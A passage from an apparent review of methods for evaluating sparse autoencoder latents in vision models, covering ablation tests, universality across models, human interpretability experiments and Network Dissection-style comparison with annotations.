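Blurring only the patches where a latent is most active may also miss what made it fire, because in a ViT a latent can fire on one patch in response to something in another. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) examines this in CLIP with insertion tests, which involve starting from a blank image, adding patches of the original one at a time, and recording how quickly a latent's activation returns. Adding patches in order of their estimated influence on the latent restored its activation much faster than adding them in order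 of how active the latent was on each.

### How few latents are enough

Instead of removing one latent, researchers can keep a few and remove all the rest. Zhu and Luo did this with their gated SAE, testing its shared and private dictionaries separately. They trained a simple linear classifier on each model's activations, averaged over the patches, and then gave it the SAE's reconstruction instead. For each image, they ranked the latents by their contribution to the score of the correct class. With *s* for the score from the full reconstruction, they calculated

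sufficiency = (s − score with only the top k latents) / |s|

comprehensiveness = (s − score without the top k latents) / |s|

Suppose the full score is 8, the top ten latents alone give 6, and everything else gives 2. Sufficiency is then 0.25 and comprehensiveness is 0.75. Lower sufficiency is better, despite the name.

With only the top ten shared latents, the classifier made the same prediction as with the full dictionary for 62 to 88% of images, depending on the model. Without those ten, agreement was 26 to 48%. The shared latents did far better on these measures than the private ones and nearly as well as all latents together. All three sets did better than a dictionary of random perpendicular directions.

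These numbers show that a few latents carry most of the evidence for a class in a given image. They are weaker evidence that shared concepts matter more than private ones, because the training loss rewards the shared dictionary for reconstructing the activations by itself. A dictionary that captures most of the activations will also capture most of the class information. The tests also measure the output of a classifier that Zhu and Luo added, so they show that the information is available, not that DINOv2 or SigLIP uses it.

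The number of latents needed for accurate classification also depends on the SAE. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) compares several designs on ImageNet and, judging by its column labels, switches on only a fixed number of latents at a time. With all 49,152 latents, a conventional SAE reached an accuracy of 63.7% and the new design 65.1%. With 50 latents, the figures were 34.9% and 60.0%. The two full dictionaries preserve nearly the same information about the classes, but the new design concentrates it in far fewer latents. A latent's importance therefore depends partly on the dictionary, so researchers comparing models should use the same SAE design for all of them.

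### Switching off matched units

The most direct test of whether shared units matter comes from a language model. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* tests Pythia-160M, where 2,672 of the 36,864 feedforward units, or about 7%, had a mutual best match in GPT-2. When the researchers set all the matched units to zero, perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text, rose sharply. It rose much more than when they switched off the same number of unmatched units with the same distribution over the layers, a comparison they repeated with five different samples.

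The control rules out the possibility that matched units seem important only because of their layers. But it doesn't account for how often or how strongly units fire, and zeroing a very active unit disturbs a network more than zeroing one that is usually near zero. The experiment also covers only one small text model. Its result makes it plausible that shared units matter more in vision models too, but the study doesn't report the same test for them.

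### Do shared concepts matter more?

Three studies of vision models correlate universality with importance, and their results range from almost nothing to a very strong relationship.

| Study | Universality | Importance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thasarathan and colleagues, all latents | Number of patches on which the latent fires in all three models | Energy | 0.63 |
| The same, latents with at least 1,000 such patches | As above | Energy | 0.89 |
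| Cornet and colleagues | Best correlation of a CLIP latent with any SigLIP2 latent | Activation summed over all images | 0.36 |
| Mahner and colleagues, all 8,100 dimensions | Similarity to counterparts in 161 other models, corrected for chance | Loss of fit when the dimension is dropped | 0.01 |
| The same, median within a model | As above | As above | 0.08 |

Part of the correlation Thasarathan and colleagues found between co-fires and energy comes from the measures themselves, because the study used the number of co-fires, not the co-fire proportion. Suppose one latent fires on 100,000 patches in each model and another on 10,000, and half of each latent's firings are co-fires. By proportion, the two are equally universal. But the first has 50,000 co-fires and the second 5,000, and if they are equally strong when active, their energies differ a hundredfold. A dictionary of latents that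 differed only in how often they fired would show a strong correlation between co-fires and energy, even though none was more universal than another.

The rise from 0.63 to 0.89 is not much more persuasive, because the minimum of 1,000 co-fires tends to exclude latents that would count against the claim. A latent that is very energetic in one model but rarely fires in the others would be such a counterexample, and it has few co-fires.

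The co-fire proportion also falls with energy, but chance and the joint training could both contribute to that. So the study shows that the highest-energy latents in this dictionary tend to be active in all three models, but not that a concept matters more because it is shared.

Cornet and colleagues trained their SAEs separately, which removes the effect of joint training. Their measure of universality also has no built-in link with frequency, because a correlation between two latents does not depend on how large or how common the activations are. Their figure of 0.36 is therefore better evidence of a real relationship. The relationship is modest, with summed activation accounting for about 13% of the variance in how well latents match, and the figure comes from a single pair of models, both trained on images with captions. Frequency could still affect the result indirectly. Rarely used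 latents often fail to reappear even when an SAE is retrained on the same model, so they may lack a match in SigLIP2 because the SAEs are unreliable, even if both models represent the same concepts.

Mahner and colleagues measured importance by removing one of a model's 50 dimensions and recording how much less of the variance in its image similarities the rest accounted for:

importance(k) = R²(all 50 dimensions) − R²(all except k)

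A dimension with high loadings on many images affects more pairs of images, so breadth probably still raises this measure. But breadth no longer raises universality automatically, because Mahner and colleagues corrected each match for the overlap expected from shuffled dimensions of the same breadth. With this correction, the correlation between universality and this measure almost vanished. Dimensions found in only one or a few models contributed as much to a model's similarity structure as widely shared ones.

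This is the strongest evidence against a general link between universality and importance, but it concerns only 50 broad dimensions per model. The relationship could be different in an SAE, which has thousands of latents, many of them rare. The studies also use different models, images and decomposition methods, so frequency may not explain the whole gap between 0.63 and 0.01. None of the three correlations involves the models' outputs.

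Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, come closer to connecting a concept's universality with its effect on a model's output. They extract concepts from one classifier and try to predict each concept's strength in an image from another classifier's activations. If the prediction is poor, the second network doesn't represent the concept well, at least in a form that a linear map can recover. To estimate importance, they increase the concepts from zero to their actual strengths and calculate how much each one contributes to the change in the class score. Some concepts were important to one model but poorly represented in the other.

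They also replace one concept's strengths in the first network with those predicted from the other network, and check whether the first network still makes the same decision. As a baseline, they use strengths predicted from the first network's own activations, which separates errors of the prediction method from real differences between the networks. The test shows what a model would lose if it had only the other model's version of a concept. Some important concepts are not shared, but shared concepts may still matter more on average.

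A first step would be to repeat Thasarathan and colleagues' analysis using co-fire proportions, comparing them with a shuffled baseline and holding firing frequency constant. If the correlation disappeared, firing frequency would explain it.

A fuller test would need at least two separately trained SAEs per model, so that researchers could exclude latents that don't reappear. They would pair each widely shared latent with an unshared one from the same layer that fires equally often and equally strongly, remove each from the activations, and measure the change in the model's output. That output would be the class scores for a classifier, the match between image and caption for CLIP, and the output vector for DINOv2. The layer should come before the last block, because a standard ViT classifier reads the class from a single class token, which changes to the patches after that block can't affect.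 Since suppressing individual latents had little effect on the aircraft network, the researchers should also remove latents in groups. If removing shared latents still changed the output more than removing their partners did, universality would be a sign of importance and not just of frequent use.

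## Asking people whether the examples belong together

A latent can change a model's output even if the images that activate it make no sense to people as a group. Coherence and meaningfulness depend on what people see, so the most direct test is to show people the images and ask them. Chiaburu and colleagues note that studies of vision SAEs often skip this step and report only how well the SAE rebuilds activations and how its dictionary is structured.

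Four tasks are common. In each of them, people can do well without knowing exactly what a unit or latent detects.

| Task | What people do | Score from guessing | How to succeed without knowing the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the intruder | Pick the one image, usually out of five or six, that doesn't belong | 17 to 20% | Notice any difference, such as colour |
| Choose the coherent set | Pick the set that belongs together over a random one | 50% | Reject the set that looks random |
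| Predict the response | Study images with strong and weak responses, then pick which of two new images excites the unit | 50% | Rule out the new image that resembles the weak responses |
| Name the concept | Write a word or phrase, which researchers compare with other people's | No fixed value | Use a broad word such as "animal" |

### Coherent images without an agreed name

Ghorbani and colleagues used three of these tasks to check the concepts they had extracted from pieces of photographs. In one, 30 people looked for the intruder among six pieces. They found it in 99% of the questions about extracted concepts and 97% of those about hand-labelled concepts. Each person answered 15 questions of each kind, so the difference is about a third of a question per person. Both scores are too close to the maximum to rank one kind of concept above the other. The extraction method had also discarded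 each group's outliers, which makes intruders easier to spot.

In another experiment, 30 people saw four pieces belonging to one concept beside four random pieces from photographs of the same class. They chose the real concept 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word. On average, only 56% used the most common word or a synonym of it, and the two most common words together covered 77% of the answers.

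People can see that examples belong together without agreeing on what they share. Some of this disagreement is only about how specific to be. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", and both answers fit a picture of a face. But the choice of word matters for any claim about the model, because a detector of people should respond to a hand and a detector of faces should not. An intruder test with five faces and a patch of asphalt wouldn't settle which word is right, but one with five faces and a hand would at least show whether people see the faces as a separate group.

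*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) made the intruder harder to find by taking it from a different concept of the same class, so people couldn't find it just by noticing another kind of object. Participants still identified the intruders well enough for the study to call the concepts coherent. Splitting a concept into narrower ones made the task slightly easier for lay people, but the improvement was not significant for experts in machine learning.

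In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) asked 72 people to pick out images that didn't belong, choose the image that best represented a concept, and name sets of images. The concepts from the researchers' own model were easier to interpret than those from comparable models. But these models are designed to learn a small set of concepts, so the result is weak evidence about concepts in ordinary vision models.

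### Predicting what will excite a unit

The prediction task is closer to the purpose of a label, since someone who knows what a unit detects should be able to predict its response to a new image. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used this task to compare photographs with synthesised images as explanations of units in InceptionV1. Participants saw nine reference images that excited a unit strongly and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more.

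Ten people were right 82% of the time with synthesised references and 92% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. They also answered almost four seconds faster with photographs. Without any references, they were close to chance. The gap was larger in a second experiment with 23 people, who were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthesised images. When people saw only one strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 64% for synthesised images.

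Photographs have an advantage in this experiment because the new images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. But their experiment doesn't test whether synthesis can separate a plane from the sky behind it, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the unit's range and usually differed in many ways.

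Borowski and colleagues also compared units researchers had picked for their clarity with randomly chosen ones. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference wasn't significant. This eases the worry that published examples are unusually clear, though the sample was small. However, the researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right image and couldn't explain how they had done it.

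### Nine models and a harder version of the task

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the prediction task to more than 1,900 people online. The study tested 767 randomly chosen units from nine models, including InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), several ResNets and two ViTs. About 30 people judged each unit. The study collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed every quality check.

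With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time, and the models differed little. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, the oldest and smallest. ConvNeXt and the ViTs were somewhat harder to interpret. Synthesised images helped people less than photographs did for every model the researchers tested them on.

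The figure of 80% applies to the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs are among those that activate the unit most and least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two ResNet50s with less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's activations, and kept the references the same. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where an image still activates the unit more than 99% of images do. With synthesised references, it fell nearly to chance. Units that people found easy to judge with the most extreme photographs were not reliably easy with the less extreme ones.

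One possible defence is that a unit responds to one thing at its highest activations and another at lower ones, so the references don't explain the new images. Zimmermann and colleagues considered this and found that activations taper off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top. But two concepts can produce overlapping activations, so a smooth curve doesn't rule out a unit like the one that responds strongly to snow and less strongly to dogs. Either way, people who have seen only the top-activating images know little about how the unit responds to most others. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports a similar problem with written descriptions, which tend to be too specific when they are based only on the strongest responses.

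An intruder test can reduce this dependence by drawing its examples from the whole range of activations. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) does this for a language model, averaging the score over ten levels of activation. Its judge is another language model, but human raters could use the same design.

### Answers by elimination

People can also solve the prediction task by working out what the unit doesn't detect. If the weak references all show monkeys and one of the new images shows a monkey, the other is probably the right answer, whatever it shows.

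*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. The study replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about the concept. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet50 and 53.6% for a ViT.

The baseline therefore differs between models, which can change which one ranks higher. In Zimmermann and colleagues' data, the ResNet50 scored 83% and the ViT 80%, but the ResNet50 was 23 points above its own baseline and the ViT was 27 above its own. Subtracting the baseline is a rough correction, since people who understand the strong references may not need elimination. Even so, a three-point difference between models is clearly weak evidence for ranking one above the other.

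Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, had already tried to block this shortcut by choosing weak references that showed the same kinds of scene or object as the strong ones. If a unit responded to something in pictures of fish, the weak references would also show fish where possible. Colin and colleagues report that this only partly worked.

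### What an average can hide

Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit from larger models. However, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* used VLM judgements and found that, as models grow, the units matched across models become more selective while the other units become less selective.

Both findings can be true, because matched units make up a smaller share of a larger model. The numbers in the table are invented, but the matched units grow at about the rate the study reports.

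| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| All units | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Matched units | 200 | 800 |
| Monosemantic among matched units | 50% | 90% |
| Monosemantic among the rest | 30% | 29% |
| Monosemantic overall | 34% | 34% |

The matched units improve a great deal, but the average stays the same. A random sample of 84 units from each model, about the number Zimmermann and colleagues took, would contain around 17 matched units from the small model and 7 from the large one, too few to reveal the improvement even if someone knew which units were matched.

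The two studies also barely overlap in model size. The largest model that people judged had 89 million weights, while the models in the comparison of matched units range from about 80 million to 5 billion. The studies also measure different things. One uses a VLM's judgement of 20 top-activating images, which can't stand in for the other's measure, a person's prediction about a new image. Repeating the prediction task with equal numbers of matched and unmatched units from each model would show whether people find the same difference between the two groups.

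### Do latents beat units?

If single units are often polysemantic, people should find SAE latents easier to understand. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tested this in every layer of a supervised ViT. The researchers rated 640 examples per layer as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which came from latents and which from units. Because they might have recognised the kinds of concept they were hoping for, they also recruited 16 people from outside the field. Both groups rated latents as more interpretable than units in every layer.

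These ratings record whether people think they understand a set of images, not whether they do. The 2024 study by Colin and colleagues used the prediction task instead, with 481 participants and two convolutional networks. It found directions using non-negative matrix factorisation, which also rebuilds activations from a dictionary but allows no negative numbers. For each of 80 units per network, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most, extracted ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants then made predictions for either the unit or the direction kept for it.

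| Network | Correct for units | Correct for directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with weak references of similar content | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with weak references of similar content | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Directions outperformed units each time. Predictions about directions became more accurate in deeper layers, while predictions about units showed no reliable trend. In the two controlled experiments, people found ResNet50 easier to interpret than VGG16 when they judged directions, but not when they judged units. Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that models hardly differ in interpretability may therefore hold only for units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also favours directions, here the principal components of AlexNet's activations, over units.

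The human evidence consistently favours learned directions, but the margin in the prediction task is modest, at 4 to 9 percentage points. For SAE latents, the evidence comes mainly from ratings. It also doesn't show how many of an SAE's latents are coherent, since a latent can be clearer than a unit and still be hard to understand.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues (2026) replaced the choice between two images with tasks that people could not solve by ruling out an option. They trained a separate SAE on each of six ViTs and showed people nine photographs that strongly activated a latent, with heatmaps of where it responded, and a synthesised image. Some participants then clicked where they expected the latent to respond in a new photograph. Others described the latent in their own words and said how confident they were. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

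To score a click, the researchers ranked the pixels of the new photograph's heatmap from weakest to strongest. Let *p* be the rank of the clicked pixel, from 0 to 1, and *m* the rank of the heatmap's average value. For clicks above the average, the score is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m)

If the average lies at rank 0.6 and the click at 0.9, the score is 0.875. A similar formula covers clicks below the average, so a score of 0.5 always means the click was no better than an average spot, whether the latent responds in one corner or across half the image. The table gives the median scores multiplied by 100. A language model measures agreement as the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent, so it isn't the percentage of people who agree.

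| Model | Pointing | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT, small | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised ViT, medium | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's latents, but they were worst at predicting where those latents would respond and agreed least on what the latents meant. Confidence is therefore a poor sign that a label is right, which is also a reason to trust labels less when researchers assign them after looking at a few pictures.

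The four newer models all did worse than the supervised ViT of the same size. Colin and colleagues link this to how widely the latents respond, since models whose latents respond in small, well-defined areas scored higher on both tasks. This explanation is tentative because the study had only six models. The choice of latents may also have favoured the supervised ViTs, because the researchers picked the latents that contributed most to naming ImageNet classes, which is close to what these ViTs learned to do.

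The Universal SAE also uses DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT. Although the latents here came from separate SAEs, the differences between the models are a good reason to test a shared concept on each model's images separately. People might recognise "dog face" at once in the ViT's examples but struggle to see it in DINOv2's.

A task from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) could be adapted to test whether two models' versions of a shared concept look alike. In the original task, participants see three sets of ten images, two from one unit and one from another, and pick the odd set out. In the adapted task, two sets would come from SigLIP's response to a shared latent and the third from DINOv2's, with no photograph appearing twice. People should be unable to tell which set is the odd one, and success well above one in three would mean that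 the models' versions of the concept look different.

### Cost and the choice of raters

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, or about $3.60 per unit. At that rate, testing each of the Universal SAE's 6,144 latents in all three models would cost about $66,000. In 2026, Colin and colleagues kept costs down by testing more latents with fewer trials each. This gives a stable average for a model, but they collected only about one to three clicks per latent in their pointing task, too few to judge whether a particular latent is coherent.

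How a question is asked also affects the answers. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue against fine-grained rating scales because people interpret the points on the scale differently. They instead asked people to choose the better of two examples. They also found that the usual rectangle around an active region can include part of a bird when the network is responding to the background. Raters would then find the concept clear for the wrong reason, so Davoodi and colleagues outlined the active area itself.

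Expertise seems to matter less than one might expect for prediction. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between lay people and participants who knew about convolutional networks, although 23 people are too few to rule out a small one. Expertise may matter more for naming what the images share. Ratings of the supervised ViT's latents were lower in the middle layers than in early and late ones. The researchers who annotated these latents found that some represented the narrow space between two objects, or geometric constructions such as vanishing points, and that it took considerable effort to see this. A lay rater who has never had reason to notice such a pattern may call the images random, and might say the same of images for the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1.

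When lay raters give such a latent many different names, the latent may be incoherent, or the raters may just lack a word for it. The prediction task can help separate these cases because it needs no words. If people can predict the latent's response to new images, including images that activate it only moderately, they have picked up a pattern even if they can't name it. If they can't predict it at first, feedback after each answer, which Borowski and colleagues gave their participants, might teach them to see the pattern.

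## Comparing concepts with human-annotated and edited images

Asking new raters about every latent is expensive, but people have already marked what appears in large numbers of photographs, mostly to train and test other vision models, and researchers can reuse these annotations. If a latent fires on the pixels that annotators marked as "lamp" and rarely anywhere else, it probably detects lamps, or something that nearly always comes with them. The test is cheap and repeatable, but it only checks whether a latent matches a concept that somebody chose to annotate, so it can miss latents that are clear to people.

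### From marked pixels to a label

The method comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which merged several annotated collections into one, Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, from colours, textures and materials to parts, objects and scenes. Annotators had marked most of these concepts pixel by pixel, but the texture and scene labels apply to whole images, and a program assigned the colour labels. The procedure has five steps for each unit in a convolutional network.

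1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the area above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are in both the marked area and the annotated area by the number that are in at least one of them. This is the intersection over union (IoU).
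5. Label the unit with the highest-scoring concept, provided that its IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose the images contain 10 million pixels, so the unit's active area is about 50,000 pixels. Annotators marked 40,000 pixels as lamps, and 15,000 of those lie in the active area. The two areas together cover 50,000 + 40,000 − 15,000 = 75,000 pixels, so the IoU is 15,000 / 75,000, or 0.2, and the unit counts as a lamp detector. It would still count if the overlap were only 4,000 pixels, which gives an IoU of 0.047, even though 92% of its active area would then lie outside lamps.

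Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 200 pixels and an IoU of 0.002, so a unit that passes the cut-off does have some connection with lamps. It is much less certain that "lamp" is a good name for it. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

The 0.5% threshold excludes weaker activations, so the unit that responds strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs could be labelled a snow detector. It also limits the scores for concepts that fill much of a picture. If a concept covers a fifth of all pixels, a unit that is active on 0.5% of them can't score above 0.025.

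### How people judged the labels

Bau and colleagues checked their automatic labels on an AlexNet trained to recognise places such as kitchens and coasts. Raters saw 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of those regions. The phrase was either the automatic label or a description a person had written for the same unit. The comparison covers only units whose human description raters had already accepted, which leaves out 39 of 96 units in the first layer and 62 of 256 in the fifth.

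Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, sorted these units by the kind of concept they detect.

| Layer | Colour or texture | Material or part | Object or scene | Approval of automatic labels | Approval of human descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 0 | 2 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 98 | 2 | 26 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 108 | 15 | 124 | 54% | 83% |
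| 4 | 91 | 26 | 141 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 35 | 24 | 135 | 71% | 91% |

Colours and textures make up nearly all of the concepts in the first layer but less than 20% of those in the fifth, much as Dorszewski and colleagues later found in ViTs. The automatic labels are also worst in the first layer. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the concept list, whose colours and textures match only a minority of the early units. The results for texture units in the fifth layer are consistent with this explanation. Raters approved 96% of the human descriptions of these units but only 39% of the automatic labels, so the units had a describable texture that the procedure failed to name.

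One unit in the fourth layer was labelled "crosswalk", while people had described it as "horizontal lines". Both descriptions fit a photograph of a pedestrian crossing. If the unit detects lines, it should also respond to window blinds, but anyone relying on the label "crosswalk" would predict that it doesn't. The overlap score can be higher for the wrong name if most of the strongly lined regions in the collection are crossings.

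### Units, random directions and other networks

Researchers can also use annotations to test whether individual units detect concepts better than arbitrary directions do. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new axis was a weighted mixture of all the units. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation lost no information, because the next layer could undo it. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this by retraining the later layers, which reached an accuracy of 51.7% with the rotated activations and 51.9% with the original ones.

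In AlexNet, units match nameable concepts far better than random directions do. But random directions are a weak baseline, and people in Colin and colleagues' experiments made better predictions about learned directions than about units. Both results can be true if networks partly align concepts with units and a good decomposition can improve on that alignment. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, use Network Dissection to label learned directions, and acknowledge that gaps in the annotations may lower the scores of directions found without labels.

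The rotated network also shows that top-activating images can mislead. For one mixture of units, the most active regions looked like a consistent set of heads, but Zhou and colleagues found that, over the whole collection, the mixture overlapped less with annotated heads than the best single unit did.

Every network's units are labelled from the same list of concepts, so the labels are easy to compare. Zhou and colleagues show units for the same kinds of object in five convolutional designs trained on images of places, with IoUs above 0.25 for the best bus and aeroplane detectors. This is evidence of universality, but two units with the same label can still differ, because a single label doesn't show when a unit responds to a mixture of things. One GoogLeNet unit responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both jets and white ellipsoids.

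The kinds of detectors a network had depended on how it was trained. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles or tracking objects in video, had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. A network that learned to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, as expected, since it never receives colour as input. However, these counts depend on how well concepts line up with individual units. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training, the number of detectors dropped sharply while accuracy stayed about the same. They suspect that this step lets the network rotate its axes more freely, so the concepts may still have been present as directions across several units.

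### Rediscovering annotated classes with an SAE

If an SAE finds real concepts, some of its latents should match classes that people annotated, even though it was trained without labels. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on DINOv3's activations for ImageNet photographs. They looked for latents that matched the 151 classes of ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which annotators outlined objects and surfaces.

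For each class, they took the latent that best predicted which patches belonged to it and ranked all patches by that latent's prediction. Average precision measures how consistently the class's patches rank ahead of the others, with 1 for a perfect order. A class counts as recovered if its latent reaches an average precision of 0.3. The table also gives purity, the share of a latent's 16 most active patches that have the same label.

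| Method | Classes recovered | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (k-means) | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| Principal components | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| Matrix factorisation | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| Basic SAE | 26.4% | 0.748 |
| Best SAE | 57.6% | 0.788 |

Clustering has the highest purity but recovers the fewest classes. The strongest patches in each cluster mostly belong to one class, yet no cluster covers most of a class. An evaluation of only the strongest patches would rank clustering first.

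The best SAE recovers more than twice as many classes as the basic one from the same activations, so the number of concepts found in a model depends partly on what the SAE can separate. The best SAE combines TopK with a Matryoshka design, in which the first part of the dictionary must rebuild the activations reasonably well without the rest. This encourages the early latents to represent general concepts. The same kind of SAE recovered only 9.2% of the classes from the Perception Encoder, a model trained on images and text. This may be due to a difference between the models, or one model's activations may suit this kind of SAE better.

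Beattie and colleagues also recovered more classes from later layers. With Matryoshka SAEs on the largest model, the share rose from 7.9% in layer 14 of 24 to 40.5% in the last. ADE20K's classes are mainly objects and surfaces, so we would expect this from the usual progression towards objects. With annotated textures, the order might well be different.

In photographs of fish, an SAE recovered seven of ten annotated body parts, and parts that covered more patches matched better. A low score for a small or uncommon part is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

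In a third test, the researchers ranked latents by how well they separated pairs of butterfly subspecies that mimic each other. An expert on the team found that three to five of the top five latents for each pair corresponded to traits biologists already use, such as the shape of the rays on the hindwing. Among the images labelled as one subspecies, the one that ranked highest for that trait turned out to be a mislabelled specimen of the other. So some of a latent's apparent errors may be errors in the annotations.

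### One concept, several latents

A latent can also miss part of a class because the SAE has split the class among several latents. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) shows activation maps with holes in the middle of the object, where neighbouring patches of the same ceiling or lawn activate different latents most strongly.

They trace part of the problem to the loss. A standard SAE reconstructs each patch separately, so shuffling an image's patches would not change its loss. The loss therefore doesn't favour one latent that covers a whole lawn over three that each cover scattered pieces of it. Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, first predicts a patch's code from its neighbours, then uses other latents for what remains. Extra loss terms favour codes whose first part is similar across neighbouring patches and whose second part differs.

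On DINOv2 and ADE20K, Mencattini and colleagues took the best latent for each class and divided its F-score, which measures overlap with the annotations, by that of a classifier trained with the labels. For TopK SAEs, this ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. All four types of SAE tested improved, but reconstruction got worse, especially for fine detail that changes from patch to patch. Mencattini and colleagues hold that such detail does not contain concepts. That is true for lawns and ceilings, but bolts and thin wires are concepts that are themselves small, and comparison with outlined regions is a poor test of whether a smoother dictionary has lost them.

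Splitting can also follow levels of generality. A dictionary might have a general latent for tennis and a more specific one for tennis rackets. Ideally both would fire on a racket, but an SAE can use only a few latents at a time, so it may leave the general one off, which is known as absorption. The "tennis" latent then has an exception that its top images don't show.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such families in six types of SAE, trained on CLIP, DINOv2 and the image encoder of Gemma 4. They linked a general latent to a specific one if the general one was usually active whenever the specific one was. Most of the resulting hierarchies had only two levels. Even when both latents were active, the general one often responded more weakly when the specific one responded more strongly, an effect the researchers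 call soft absorption.

The trends were similar for all three models, which suggests that absorption comes mainly from how SAEs are trained. If the "bird" feature doesn't activate on chickens in one model's dictionary but does in another's, the models themselves may not differ.

Some of the families make sense. In one, "birds" includes chickens, and "chickens" includes roosters, hens and eggs, although angels also appear among the birds, probably because of their wings. Another, from CLIP, groups swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, which share little except the word "pool". This latent would look imprecise if compared with an annotator's labels for swimming pools, yet it follows the captions CLIP learned from. Grandien and colleagues scored the hierarchies without human judgement, using image similarities and how often and how strongly the latents fired together. They found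 these oddities by looking at examples.

### Matching a group of latents to one attribute

If several latents share a concept, researchers can compare the annotations with the group. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do this for CLIP and DINOv2 in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using one activation vector per image. They use COCO, whose images are labelled with 80 kinds of object, and CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes such as "striped belly". A latent counts as active on an image if its activation is above zero.

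The score combines precision *P*, the share of the latent's active images that have the attribute, with recall *R*, the share of images with the attribute on which the latent is active:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

F₀.₅ = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

The second version gives more weight to precision, because a latent that misses some images can still be useful if other latents cover them. The procedure picks the latent with the best F₀.₅, removes the images it accounts for, and picks the latent that best matches the remaining images. It stops when adding another latent no longer improves the group's F₁, or when the group reaches a set size, usually three.

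Suppose ten photographs show a striped belly and the dictionary has three relevant latents.

| Latent | Striped bellies on which it fires | Other images | F₀.₅ in round 1 | F₀.₅ in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Numbers 1 to 6 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| B | Numbers 7 to 10 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C | All ten | 5 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The procedure chooses A and then B. Together they fire on all ten striped bellies and one other image, for an F₁ of 0.95. The best single latent by F₁ is C, with 0.80.

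Groups of latents did better than single latents for every type of SAE in the study. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per attribute, half of the bird attributes needed no more than five. They doubt that an SAE has properly learned an attribute that needs more than ten.

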